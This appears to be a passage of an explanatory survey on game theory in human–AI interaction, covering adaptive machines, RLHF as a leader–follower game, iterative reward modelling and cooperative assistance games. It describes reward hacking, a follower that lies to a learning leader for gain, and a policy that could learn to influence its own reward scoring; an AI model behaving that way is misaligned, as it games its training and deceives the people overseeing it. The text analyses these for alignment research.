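machine's cost = ½(m − h)².

The person wants h near 1 and m near 0, while the machine's cost is lowest when m equals h. If each treats the other's number as fixed, the person picks h = 1 and the machine picks m = 1. At this Nash equilibrium, the person's cost is 0.5. If the person leads, they can rely on the machine to match h, so their cost becomes ½(h − 1)² + ½h². This is lowest at h = m = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. The machine's cost is zero in both cases.

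Now suppose nobody has assigned the roles, and the person searches by trial and error, starting from h = m = 1. They try h = 0.9. If the machine adapts slowly, m is still about 1 when the person checks the result, and the cost has risen from 0.5 to 0.505, so the person returns to h = 1. If the machine adapts quickly, m has already dropped to 0.9 and the cost has fallen to 0.41, so the person keeps lowering h.

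More generally, suppose the machine covers a fraction k of the distance to its new target before the person judges the result. The person stops searching when (h − 1) + km = 0. Since m = h once both have stopped adjusting, h = 1/(1 + k). As k increases from 0 to 1, the outcome moves from the Nash equilibrium to the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, with h = ⅔ at k = ½.

The machine's speed matters here because the person judges each move after the machine has reacted. A person who followed the slope of their cost with m held fixed, which is h − 1, would end up at h = 1 whatever the machine's speed. Fiez and colleagues build the follower's reaction into the leader's update rule, but a person can get the same information by waiting for the machine to react.

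### What people did

*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) tested these predictions on people recruited online. Participants moved a cursor from side to side to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The cursor's position set h, and the bar's height showed the participant's current cost, which also depended on the machine's hidden action m. Each of the three experiments had a different group of 20 people, who each received a flat $2.

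The cost functions were a more elaborate version of the example above, designed so that each kind of leadership would produce a different result. They give the following values.

| Outcome | h, m | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human leads | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each correctly predicts how the other reacts | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
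| Machine leads by fixing a rule | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the machine adjusted m by gradient descent at one of seven rates, from 0 to 1. Each participant had two 40-second trials at each rate, in random order. As the rate rose, the typical outcome moved from the Nash equilibrium to the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium. At the slowest rate, people's actions differed significantly from the Stackelberg prediction but not from the Nash prediction, and at the fastest rate it was the other way round.

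The two extremes are a less demanding test than the intermediate rates. At rate 0 the researchers held the machine at its Nash action, and at rate 1 it copied the person's action immediately, so in both cases the participant only had to find the lowest point of a fixed curve. At intermediate rates the curve seems to shift as the person explores it, so those results are better evidence of what happens when both sides adapt. Also, a non-significant difference among 20 people is only weak evidence that they had reached the predicted point.

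*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found the same shift in games where one or both players controlled two numbers. The study tested three versions, with 30 people each, at adaptation rates of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. When both players controlled two numbers, people ended up near the Nash equilibrium at a rate of 0.001, about halfway between the two equilibria at 0.01, and near the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium at 0.1.

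Another 30 people played that version with a different display. Instead of seeing only their current cost, they saw a seven-by-seven grid of dots around the cursor, shaded to show what each nearby move would cost if the AI stayed where it was. Their actions shifted towards the Nash equilibrium. At the middle rate, their costs rose instead of continuing to fall.

The simple model predicts this. The grid shows the slope of the cost with the machine's action held fixed, so a person who follows that slope ignores the machine's reaction. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the grid when they couldn't anticipate the AI. They also simulated a person who tries two nearby actions, lets the machine take ten steps after each, and moves towards the one with the lower cost. The simulated outcomes again moved from Nash to Stackelberg as the machine sped up.

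With the plain display, the AI's cost was lowest, at nearly zero, when it adapted at the middle rate. Isa and colleagues had placed the AI's ideal outcome halfway between the two equilibria, and at that rate people happened to settle close to it. Choosing how quickly a machine adapts can therefore be a way of leading, since a designer who wanted to minimize the AI's cost would have chosen the middle rate, even though people did better with a faster machine.

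In Chasnov and colleagues' other two experiments, the machine used a rule for responding to the person and revised it between pairs of 20-second trials. In the second experiment, it shifted its action slightly between the two trials of each pair, estimated how the person reacted, and adopted the rule that would be best if the person kept reacting that way. But people adapted to the new rule too. Over ten rounds, the rules moved significantly towards the point at which both sides predict each other correctly, though the shift in actions was not significant. The change helped the person at the machine's expense, so better predictions don't always help the player who makes them.

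The machine ended up leading in the third experiment. It used the rule m = Lh and tried two slightly different values of L in each pair of trials. It then moved L in whichever direction lowered its own cost, without ever estimating what the person wanted.

This works because the rule m = Lh can cancel the part of the person's cost that is proportional to h. That part is (2/15 − 22L/75)h, which is zero at L = 5/11. The person then does best at h = 0, where the rule gives m = 0, the machine's ideal outcome. After ten updates, people's actions had moved significantly away from the human-led equilibrium towards this point, and the machine's cost was not significantly above its minimum, although the rules themselves had not fully converged.

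The machine led in this experiment through the part of its behaviour that changed slowly. It responded to the person at every instant, as a follower would, but it changed the rule for those responses only between pairs of trials. The person was therefore optimising within a rule that the machine had fixed. Game theorists call the result a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. By the costs in the table, people do worse there than when they lead, but better than at the Nash equilibrium.

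### A follower who looks ahead

A follower can also gain an advantage by choosing responses that mislead a leader that is still learning. Suppose the leader in the U/D game doesn't know the follower's switching point and tests it by playing U with probability 0.4 for one round. If the follower plays R, the leader will keep playing U with probability 0.4 from then on. If the follower plays L, the leader will conclude that 0.4 is too high and always play D.

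An honest follower plays R and earns 0.6 in every round. A follower who looks ahead plays L in the test, earning 0.4, and then switches to R and earns 1 in every later round. By lying, it loses 0.2 once and gains 0.4 in each later round, while the leader gets 3 per round instead of 3.4. A follower who shared the leader's goal would have no reason to lie, and might instead depart from its best response in order to inform the leader.

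If the follower discounts the future, the leader can remove the incentive to lie by reacting slowly. Suppose the test starts to affect the leader's play n rounds later. With a discount factor γ, the follower then loses 0.2 by lying and gains 0.4γⁿ/(1 − γ). Honesty becomes the better choice with a delay of 29 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 528 rounds at γ = 0.99. If the follower doesn't discount at all, no delay is long enough, because changing the leader's play in even one later round outweighs the loss. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Haghtalab and colleagues (2022) that extends learning from best responses to followers who look ahead but discount the future.

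The leader can also learn from many followers. A follower who plays only once gains nothing by misleading the leader to influence later rounds, unless they care about the followers who come next. *Deep mechanism design* describes a related training method for AI systems that set social or economic policies. Simulated players adapt quickly to a fixed policy, while the policy changes slowly, over many batches of new players. The slow changes are meant to keep learning stable, because a policymaker that adapts as fast as the players is always responding to behaviour they have already abandoned. The method also leaves each player little time to benefit from misleading the policymaker.

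Even with new followers, the leader can't ignore its past, because they may know its record. Hebbar and Langbort (2024), in *Responding to Promises*, study followers who respond to a weighted average of the leader's past commitments instead of only the current one. Voters who judge a politician's promise by earlier ones are an example. Because the followers remember, each commitment also affects how later followers respond, even though none of them are trying to mislead anyone.

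If the followers remember B rounds and are Boltzmann-rational, the leader can still learn to do nearly as well as with its best fixed commitment, with a total shortfall over T rounds that grows no faster than √(BT). The followers' imperfection helps because a small change in the leader's reputation shifts their choices only slightly, whereas a perfect best response can change abruptly. The guarantee requires the leader to know the payoffs of every possible type of follower and to learn after each round which type it faced. Hebbar and Langbort leave open the case where the leader sees only the follower's response, which is usually the case when an AI deals with a person.

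## Designing a reward for an AI that will optimise it

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the designer of the reward model is the leader and the language model's training process is the follower. This follower's best response has a simple formula, whereas the people in the cursor experiments were hard to predict.

Developers fit the reward model r to people's choices between pairs of answers. They usually assume that people prefer answer y to answer y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ again maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. They then train the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for straying far from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage. The designer therefore commits to the reward model and to a weight τ on that penalty.

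For a given prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − τ Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. To find the best response, let π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = τ log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

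τ log Z − τ Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y)).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is the KL divergence between π and π*, multiplied by −τ, so the objective is highest when π = π*. The follower's best response is therefore

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ).

This is the Boltzmann-rational rule with β = 1/τ, except that it gives more weight to answers that were already more likely under the reference policy. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving τ.

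### A small error in the reward

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. Answer a has a true value of 1, a modelled reward of 1 and a reference probability of 0.9. Answer b has a true value of −1, a modelled reward of 1.2 and a reference probability of 0.1. After training, the odds of b against a are (1/9) × exp(0.2/τ).

| Penalty weight τ | Probability of b | Average modelled reward | Average true value |
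|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.10 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 1.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | above 0.999 | 1.20 | about −1 |

A designer who watches only the modelled reward sees steady improvement as τ falls, while the true value collapses. The error in the reward model looks minor, since a gap of 0.2 predicts that 55% of people prefer b. If people's choices depended on the true values in the same way, 88% would prefer a.

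AI researchers call this reward hacking. Garrido-Merchán compares it to a contractor making the most of a badly written contract, because the follower is responding correctly to a leader who committed to the wrong reward.

### What an anticipating designer would change

A designer who foresaw this response could raise τ, but every finite τ leaves the true value below the 0.8 that the reference policy achieved. A high τ also limits the benefit of a correct reward. If the reward model gave a and b their true values, training at τ = 1 would raise the average true value to 0.97, and a lower τ would raise it further. The right τ therefore depends on the size of the reward model's errors relative to the real differences between answers. Collecting more human comparisons of a and b before training is the more direct remedy.

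Even a correct reward may not be the best one to commit to. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who values a politically neutral answer at 2 and a slanted one at 1. The reference policy gives the slanted answer 90% of the time. With the user's values as rewards and τ = 1, training raises the probability of the neutral answer from 10% to only 23%. Rewards of 3 and 0 raise it to 69%, which increases the user's average value from 1.23 to 1.69. Like the teacher of the halfway learner, the designer exaggerates because the follower goes only part of the way.

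Exaggerating rewards without limit would cancel the penalty, so Wang, Lin and colleagues restrict rewards to between 0 and a cap B. They prove that the best reward gives B to every answer whose value to the user is above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. Raising one answer's reward shifts probability to it from all the others, which helps the user only if that answer is better than the average. The threshold is therefore the average value the user ends up with.

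For example, suppose the reference policy gives answers worth 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and τ = 1. If the reward is capped at 1, the designer should give the full reward to both the middle and best answers, which makes the average value 0.81. If the cap is 3, the designer should reward only the best answer, which raises the average to 1.48.

Wang, Lin and colleagues estimate the threshold for each prompt from a sample of the reference policy's answers. They tested the method by steering fixed models as they generated text. With GPT-4 as the judge, the method won or tied more than 66% of comparisons with each baseline, averaged across settings. Because ties count as successes, a method only as good as the baseline would score somewhat above 50%.

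The method relies on the designer's estimate of what the user values, and if that estimate is wrong, exaggerating the reward makes the error worse. In the example with a and b, if the designer mistakenly thought the user preferred b, a cap of 1 at τ = 1 would set the reward to 1 for b and 0 for a, and the average true value would be 0.54 instead of 0.76.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes that the modelled reward is flawed and trains the policy against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with it. This could protect against an answer like b if such answers were rare exceptions to a mostly sound reward. It wouldn't help if a and b were the only answers, because the two rewards would then be perfectly negatively correlated.

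### When no single reward fits

All these remedies assume there is a correct reward to aim for, but the pooled preferences of many people may not fit any reward function. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 35% rank them B, C, A and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle, so the result of RLHF depends on which comparisons developers collect. The reward model puts A first if they collect no comparisons of A and C, but B first if they collect none of A and B.

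Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the reward model and use a game between two AI policies. The human is no longer the leader and only supplies the preferences. The leader π writes an answer y to a prompt x, and the follower ω reads y before writing an alternative y′ that people should like better. If p(y ≻ y′ | x) is the probability that people prefer y, the objective is

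max over π of min over ω of E[p(y ≻ y′ | x) + τ_F KL(ω ‖ ω_ref) − τ_L KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

The two KL terms keep each policy near its own reference policy. When both weights are positive, the game has exactly one solution. The follower's policy in that solution follows the same RLHF formula, with the probability that people prefer y′ to y as the reward. Pásztor and colleagues' formula for the leader omits the follower's penalty, which also varies with y, but the solution is still unique when the penalty is included.

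The order of moves matters because of the cycle. If the policies answered simultaneously, one that always gave A would lose to one that always gave C. The Nash equilibrium, ignoring penalties, is therefore to give A half the time, B 20% of the time and C 30% of the time. In the sequential game, the follower sees the leader's answer and can beat any of the three, replying to A with C, to B with A and to C with B. Randomising therefore doesn't protect the leader, so it picks the answer that loses by the least. This is A, which 40% of people prefer to C.

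Pásztor and colleagues argue that this helps a user who can ask for another answer. If the three groups are equally large, the Nash policy answers at random. A user whose favourite is A then sees it within two attempts 56% of the time and within three attempts 70% of the time. When the follower improves on each previous answer, the figures are 67% and 100%. But a program that picked at random and never repeated an answer would do just as well, so the example provides little evidence about the value of training a follower.

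Pásztor and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on preferences that combined five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. The same model played both leader and follower, and as follower it was told to improve the previous answer. The table shows how strongly the preference model favoured each role's answers over the alternatives.

| Alternative | Leader | Follower |
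|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 73% | 80% |
| RLHF | 61% | 66% |
| Training towards the Nash equilibrium | 50% | 59% |
| The leader's own answer | – | 61% |

A second attempt didn't help by itself. When the Nash-trained model tried to improve its own answers, the revisions scored 49% against the originals. The trained follower also improved answers from the other models. However, a learned preference model judged the answers, so these scores don't directly show what people would prefer.

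With an 8-billion-parameter model, the leader's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which approximates human preferences, rose from 9% to 35%, and the follower's reached 45%. On a test of how well models follow checkable instructions, the leader improved from 67% to 72%, but the follower scored only 62%. Readers might therefore prefer the revised answers even though those answers follow instructions less reliably.

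### Searching for errors in preference models

Both RLHF and the game between policies depend on a model of human preferences, and the policies they train can exploit its mistakes. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) use a similar game in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* to look for those mistakes so that people can correct them.

They trained five preference models on separate parts of a dataset. The models should agree where the data settle the question and may differ where they don't. The leader writes an answer, and the follower sees it and writes another that makes the five models disagree as much as possible about which is better. The leader tries to minimise this disagreement. The objective is thus

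min over π of max over ω of E[variance of the five predictions],

with KL penalties for both policies. The leader's job is to stop the follower from relying on quirks in one fixed set of answers. A follower trained against a fixed leader did worse on a test of following instructions.

Disagreement among the five models was a useful but imperfect sign of error. Another language model served as an oracle, standing in for human judgement. The five models' average prediction matched the oracle 92% of the time in the tenth of held-out comparisons with the least disagreement, and 59% in the tenth with the most. The method can't detect mistakes that all five models share.

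Training the two policies made high disagreement more common. About 34% of the trained policies' comparisons passed a disagreement threshold, compared with only 10% for the untrained policies. Comparisons that passed it and also contradicted the oracle made up 9.6% of the trained policies' output and 4.4% of the untrained policies' output.

That gain is per comparison generated, but human labels usually cost more than generated text. Among comparisons that passed the threshold, about 30% of the trained policies' were errors, while the figure for the untrained policies works out at about 44%. Even without a threshold, 34% of the untrained policies' comparisons were errors. A developer who could afford only a fixed number of labels might therefore find more errors by generating extra comparisons with the untrained policies and labelling those with the most disagreement. Excluding cases where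 the oracle was close to undecided narrows the gap to roughly 21% for the trained policies and 26% for the untrained ones.

Formenti and colleagues have not yet tested whether retraining on the errors makes the preference models more reliable. They also note that their experiments used small models and a synthetic oracle.

### Where training departs from the game

The best-response formula gives the policy that training would reach if it fully optimised the objective, but real training stops earlier, and how far it gets depends on the reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the answers a model is likely to give all receive similar rewards. The minimum time for a given change scales as the variance of those rewards to the power −⅓.

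In the example with a and b, the variance under the reference policy is 0.0036 for the modelled reward and 0.36 for the true values. The lower bound on training time is therefore about 4.6 times as high with the modelled reward as with the true values. A short run might do much less damage than you would expect from the table.

Because of the same effect, a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly but gives nearly equal rewards to the likely ones can train a language model more slowly than a much less accurate reward model. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a proxy sometimes worked better than training on the true reward. They also show that a reward model that works well for one language model can work badly for another, so the designer, like any teacher, needs to know the learner's starting point.

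Designers also revise the reward after seeing the result. In iterative RLHF, they collect judgements of the current policy's answers and use them to retrain the reward model. This can expose errors. For example, after training at τ = 0.1, answer b appears 45% of the time instead of 10%, so people are more likely to see it and mark it down. But the policy's answers now determine what the reward model learns, so the roles are reversed and the policy leads while the reward model follows, as in the STA-RLHF method that *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* describes.

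Standard training ignores this reversal and treats the current reward model as fixed. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that the leader's full gradient has a second term for the effect of the policy's answers on the next reward model. They argue that without this term, the policy can settle on answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers can reinforce the error. They call this alignment collapse. In their small simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true values.

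Their remedy adds an approximation of the missing term. If r(y) is the modelled reward and U(y) the true value, the simplest version adds

−(r(y) − U(y)) × ‖∇r(y)‖²

to an answer's score, where ∇r(y) measures how strongly the reward depends on the reward model's parameters. This marks down overrated answers, especially those whose rewards retraining would change most. As U is unknown in practice, another version estimates the correction from how the reward model's predictions changed in its latest update.

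However, foresight can be unsafe. The exact term also favours answers that would lead the retrained reward model to score the policy's other answers more highly, so a policy that followed it could learn to influence its own scoring. The approximation leaves out this incentive because it includes only an answer's effect on its own reward.

Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on a 1-billion-parameter language model, with a second language model standing in for human preferences. On 817 test questions, the version that used those preferences to compute the correction beat standard training by 440 to 256, with 121 ties. However, it could use the preferences directly when choosing answers, while standard training had access to them only through the reward model. The version without direct access beat standard training by 242 to 201, with 374 ties. The one-sided p-value for that result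 was 0.029, or about 0.057 two-sided, so the evidence for the version developers could use in practice is weak.

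## A human who teaches a shared goal by acting

In RLHF, the AI optimises a reward model that may contain errors, whereas in an assistance game its objective is the human's actual reward. The AI can't see this reward and has to infer it from what the human does. The human can make this easier by choosing actions that reveal the goal. The teachers in earlier sections chose lessons for a learner, but here the human's actions both teach the AI and contribute to the task.

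### A game in which only the human knows the reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) extends the two-agent Markov decision process with a set Θ of possible goals and a probability distribution P₀ over the starting state and the goal. The starting state and the goal θ are drawn from P₀ before play begins. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀. At each step both receive the same reward R(s, a, b; θ), where s is the state, a the human's action and b the AI's. The best pair of policies maximises the expected discounted sum of these rewards, averaged over the possible goals.

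An AI that watches someone's morning routine and learns that they like coffee should bring them coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. Neither the human nor the AI needs a separate bonus for teaching or learning, because both get more reward when the AI is better informed.

Planning for two players who each hold private information is extremely hard in general. Here the only private information is θ, which never changes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem with one decision-maker. That decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the AI an action and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible goal. The human takes the action listed for the true goal, and the coordinator uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for θ.

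The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP with part of the state hidden. It has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of situation and goal, so some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current situation and the AI's belief about θ. Planning is still hard because at every step the coordinator must choose a rule that assigns a human action to each possible goal. With 10 human actions and 20 goals, there are 10²⁰ such rules.

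What the AI can infer about the goal from an action depends on what the human would have done under the other goals. Teaching matters because a human who changes their rule for choosing actions also changes what the AI can infer from those actions.

### Giving up a little reward to inform

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot who make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The person first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

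A person with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that expects this concludes that θ is below 0.5, or 0.25 on average, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to this person. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. The person therefore gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

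Making one of each is better than making two staples when 1 + 50 is more than (2 + 90)(1 − θ), which means θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, it is better than making two paperclips when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. The robot's responses are still the best ones when it knows that people behave this way, so the two policies form an equilibrium. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

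Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that watches a route across a grid and then collects reward, starting from a random point. An expert route goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. An instructive route also visits other good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, robots that saw instructive routes lost significantly less reward than robots that saw expert ones.

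The instructive routes worked best when the robot expected the human to be fairly reliable but not perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a route. Many different rewards can have the same best route, so the human can't show a robot that expects perfection which of them is right.

A person often has to use the same action to teach a goal and make progress toward it. In a cooking task from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a person and a virtual robot each make one ingredient per step and have two steps to complete a recipe that only the person knows. The person can't finish it alone, so they have to choose a first ingredient that also shows the robot what to make.

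In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) proposed a solution to assistance games based on cognitive models of how people reason about each other. The human is pedagogic, choosing actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. The robot is pragmatic and interprets those actions as choices made to inform it, whereas a literal robot would interpret them only as work on the task.

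### A robot that the person can't correct

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows what a literal robot can miss in a task where a person and a robot build a shape from blocks. Only the person knows whether the target is a wide shape or an L. Two blocks are already stacked. The person places the third, and then the robot places the fourth. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the L needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect one loses 1.

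Let b be the robot's initial probability that the person wants the wide shape, and suppose the person puts a block at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape and works without error always does this. Someone who wants the L can start with either block, so the literal robot assumes that they put it at the side half the time. By Bayes' rule, its new probability for the wide shape is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b).

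If b is 0.25, this comes to 0.4. The robot then expects to earn 0.8 for the pair of blocks if it builds at the side and 1.2 if it builds on top, so it builds on top and completes the L. If the person starts on top instead, the robot is certain that they want the L and adds the side block. Either first move leads to the L, so a person who wants the wide shape can't get it.

Assuming that the person is more reliable doesn't help, because 2b/(1 + b) is the limit for a person who never errs. The same problem arises whenever b is below ⅓. More generally, if the true goal has k equally good first moves and its only rival has m, including those k, the literal robot's belief in the true goal can't exceed mb/(mb + k(1 − b)). When k equals m, the move leaves that belief at b.

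Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning that the person can't correct it in time. This depends on the person having only two moves. They leave out other moves, such as placing a block far away, which they say would typically make a robot unsure and cause it to stop. A person who could speak or remove a block would have more ways to intervene.

### How the side block becomes a signal

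Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remove the limit with a chain of four models, each of which responds to the one before.

| Model | Assumes | Chooses |
|---|---|---|
| H0, human working alone | There is no robot | Moves that are good for the task |
| R1, literal robot | The human is H0 | A response based on its updated belief, with some errors |
| H2, pedagogic human | The robot is R1 | Moves that are good once R1 has responded |
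| R3, pragmatic robot | The human is H2 | The best response to its updated belief |

H0, R1 and H2 are all Boltzmann-rational. H2 values an action a under goal θ at

Q_H2(a; θ) = Σ_b π_R1(b | a) Q_O(a, b; θ),

where the sum runs over the robot's possible actions b, π_R1 gives the literal robot's probability of each, and Q_O is the value of the two actions if both players know the goal from then on.

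This example again uses a prior of 0.25 and sets the literal robot's reliability, β_R, to 1. After a side block, the expected values are 0.8 for the side and 1.2 for the top, so the robot builds at the side with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.4)), or 0.40. After a top block, the values are 2 for the side and 0 for the top, so it builds at the side with probability 0.88. The person's moves then have the following values.

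| Person's move | Person wants the wide shape | Person wants the L |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the L now prefers to start on top, because the literal robot is then more likely to finish the shape correctly. Someone who wants the wide shape still prefers to start on the side. The two goals now have different best moves, so when the pragmatic robot sees a side block, it infers the wide shape and adds the other side block.

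The pragmatic robot becomes certain only if it assumes that the person is perfectly reliable. If the person's reliability, β_H, is 2, the robot's belief in the wide shape after a side block is 0.55, just enough for it to build the right shape. The belief is 0.86 at β_H = 5 and 0.99 at β_H = 10. At β_H = 1 it is only 0.40, so the pragmatic robot, too, builds the L.

The signal also depends on the errors of the imagined literal robot. With a prior of 0.25, a literal robot that never erred would build the L after either move, so H2 would have no reason to prefer one move over the other. Raising β_R from 1 to 10 raises the β_H needed for the pragmatic robot's belief to pass one half from about 1.7 to about 30. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the resulting convention to a Schelling point, a solution that people settle on without discussion because it stands out. Whether people would settle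 on this convention is an open question, since their reason to prefer it may be very slight.

### When one round of reasoning is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that H2 and R3 are an optimal pair in any game they call action-separable, meaning that it meets two conditions. First, each goal has its own set of best moves for H2, and these sets don't overlap. Second, after H2 signals the goal with any of these moves, the team can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

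As β_H grows without limit, H2 makes only its best moves for the true goal. None of these moves is best for any other goal, so R3 is certain of the goal after a single move. R3 then responds as a fully informed robot would. Because signaling the goal did not reduce the reward, the pair achieves the fully informed value. No pair of policies can achieve more, so neither player can gain by changing its own policy.

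The block task meets both conditions, since the full reward of 2 is still available for either shape after the human signals it. The office-supplies task doesn't, because the person with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 of reward to inform the robot. The no-overlap requirement also means there can't be more goals than human moves, so two ways of placing a block can identify at most two shapes at once.

The Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response algorithm checks the conditions. It computes the literal robot's beliefs and responses, works out H2's best moves for each goal, and rejects the game if any of these moves overlap or lose value. Its running time is proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

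The experiments calculate beliefs in the block task for a range of priors and reliabilities. The literal robot's belief levels off at 2b/(1 + b), while the pragmatic robot's approaches 1. These calculations confirm the mathematics, but they don't show that anyone would place blocks as H2 does, because no people took part.

### When the person isn't teaching

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) had already asked what happens when a robot expects teaching but the person is just doing the task. In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on grass, and it sees a person stay on the pavement. The person may have had no preference between the two. If grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden at the start, a literal robot lowers its probability that grass is allowed to ⅓. A pragmatic robot lowers it to zero, because it assumes that a teacher would have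 walked on the grass to show that it was allowed.

Milli and Dragan prove that, of the two possible mismatches, this is always the worse one. Let U be the average joint reward of a human and a robot. In the labels used above, their result is

U(H2, R3) ≥ U(H2, R1) ≥ U(H0, R1) ≥ U(H0, R3).

The left-hand inequality holds because R3 is the best response to H2, and the right-hand one holds because R1 is the best response to H0. The middle one only requires that H2 does at least as well as H0 when paired with a literal robot. The result therefore holds for every game with a joint reward, and it doesn't require the human to be perfectly rational.

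The block task shows the same order. Suppose 25% of people want the wide shape, the robot's prior is correct, and both robots always make their best response. The table gives the chance of building the right shape.

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person is not teaching | 75% | 62.5% |
| Person is teaching | 75% | 100% |

The literal robot always builds the L. The pragmatic robot fails only when someone who wants the L starts at the side, which people who aren't teaching do half the time. It therefore does better than the literal robot if more than a third of people teach. But if only 1% of people want the wide shape, about 98% must teach for the pragmatic robot to do better. Milli and Dragan's ranking shows which mismatch is worse, but choosing a robot also requires knowing how common each kind of person is.

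### What people's demonstrations showed

Milli and Dragan tested both robots on an earlier study's recordings of 60 online participants, who moved across grids of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three colours was either safe or took away 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own route. The other group knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also receive the learner's points. The robots had to infer from the routes which colours were safe.

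As the ranking predicts, the pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot was with people who were. More surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal robot, although this difference wasn't significant. The pragmatic robot did better with simulated people who followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the cause must be some difference between the model and real people.

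Variation between people explains part of the difference. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of teachers, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so this variation can't fully explain the results with real people. People must also depart from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan didn't identify.

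Giving the pragmatic robot a mixture of the two models didn't improve its accuracy, even though the mixture predicted people's actions much better. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a small example that has two equally likely goals and three actions. Action 1 occurs only under goal A, action 3 occurs only under goal B, and action 2 occurs under both. In the data, action 2 appears in one of the three examples of goal A and two of the six examples of goal B.

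| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of action 2 under goal A | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Probability of action 2 under goal B | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| Likelihood of the observed actions | 0.0033 | 0.0008 |
| Likelihood of the true goals, given the actions | 0.125 | 0.148 |

Model 1 matches the frequencies exactly, so it predicts the actions better. But under model 1, action 2 gives no information about the goal, whereas under model 2 it favours goal B, which is right in two cases out of three. (The paper gives the last figure as (⅓)(⅔)³, which would reverse the result, but its own data give (⅓)(⅔)².) A developer who picks the model that best predicts people's behaviour may therefore build a robot that is worse at inferring their goals.

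In the word-search experiment by Peltola and colleagues, people instead earned more with a learner that allowed for teaching than with a literal one. This is possibly because they saw how the learner reacted to each answer and could adjust, whereas participants in the grid study planned their routes for a learner they never saw.

### Accuracy or control

In a brief reply to Milli and Dragan, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot responds more than a literal one to what the person does, whether or not its model of the person is accurate. They argue that this gives the person more control over the outcome and makes the robot less overconfident.

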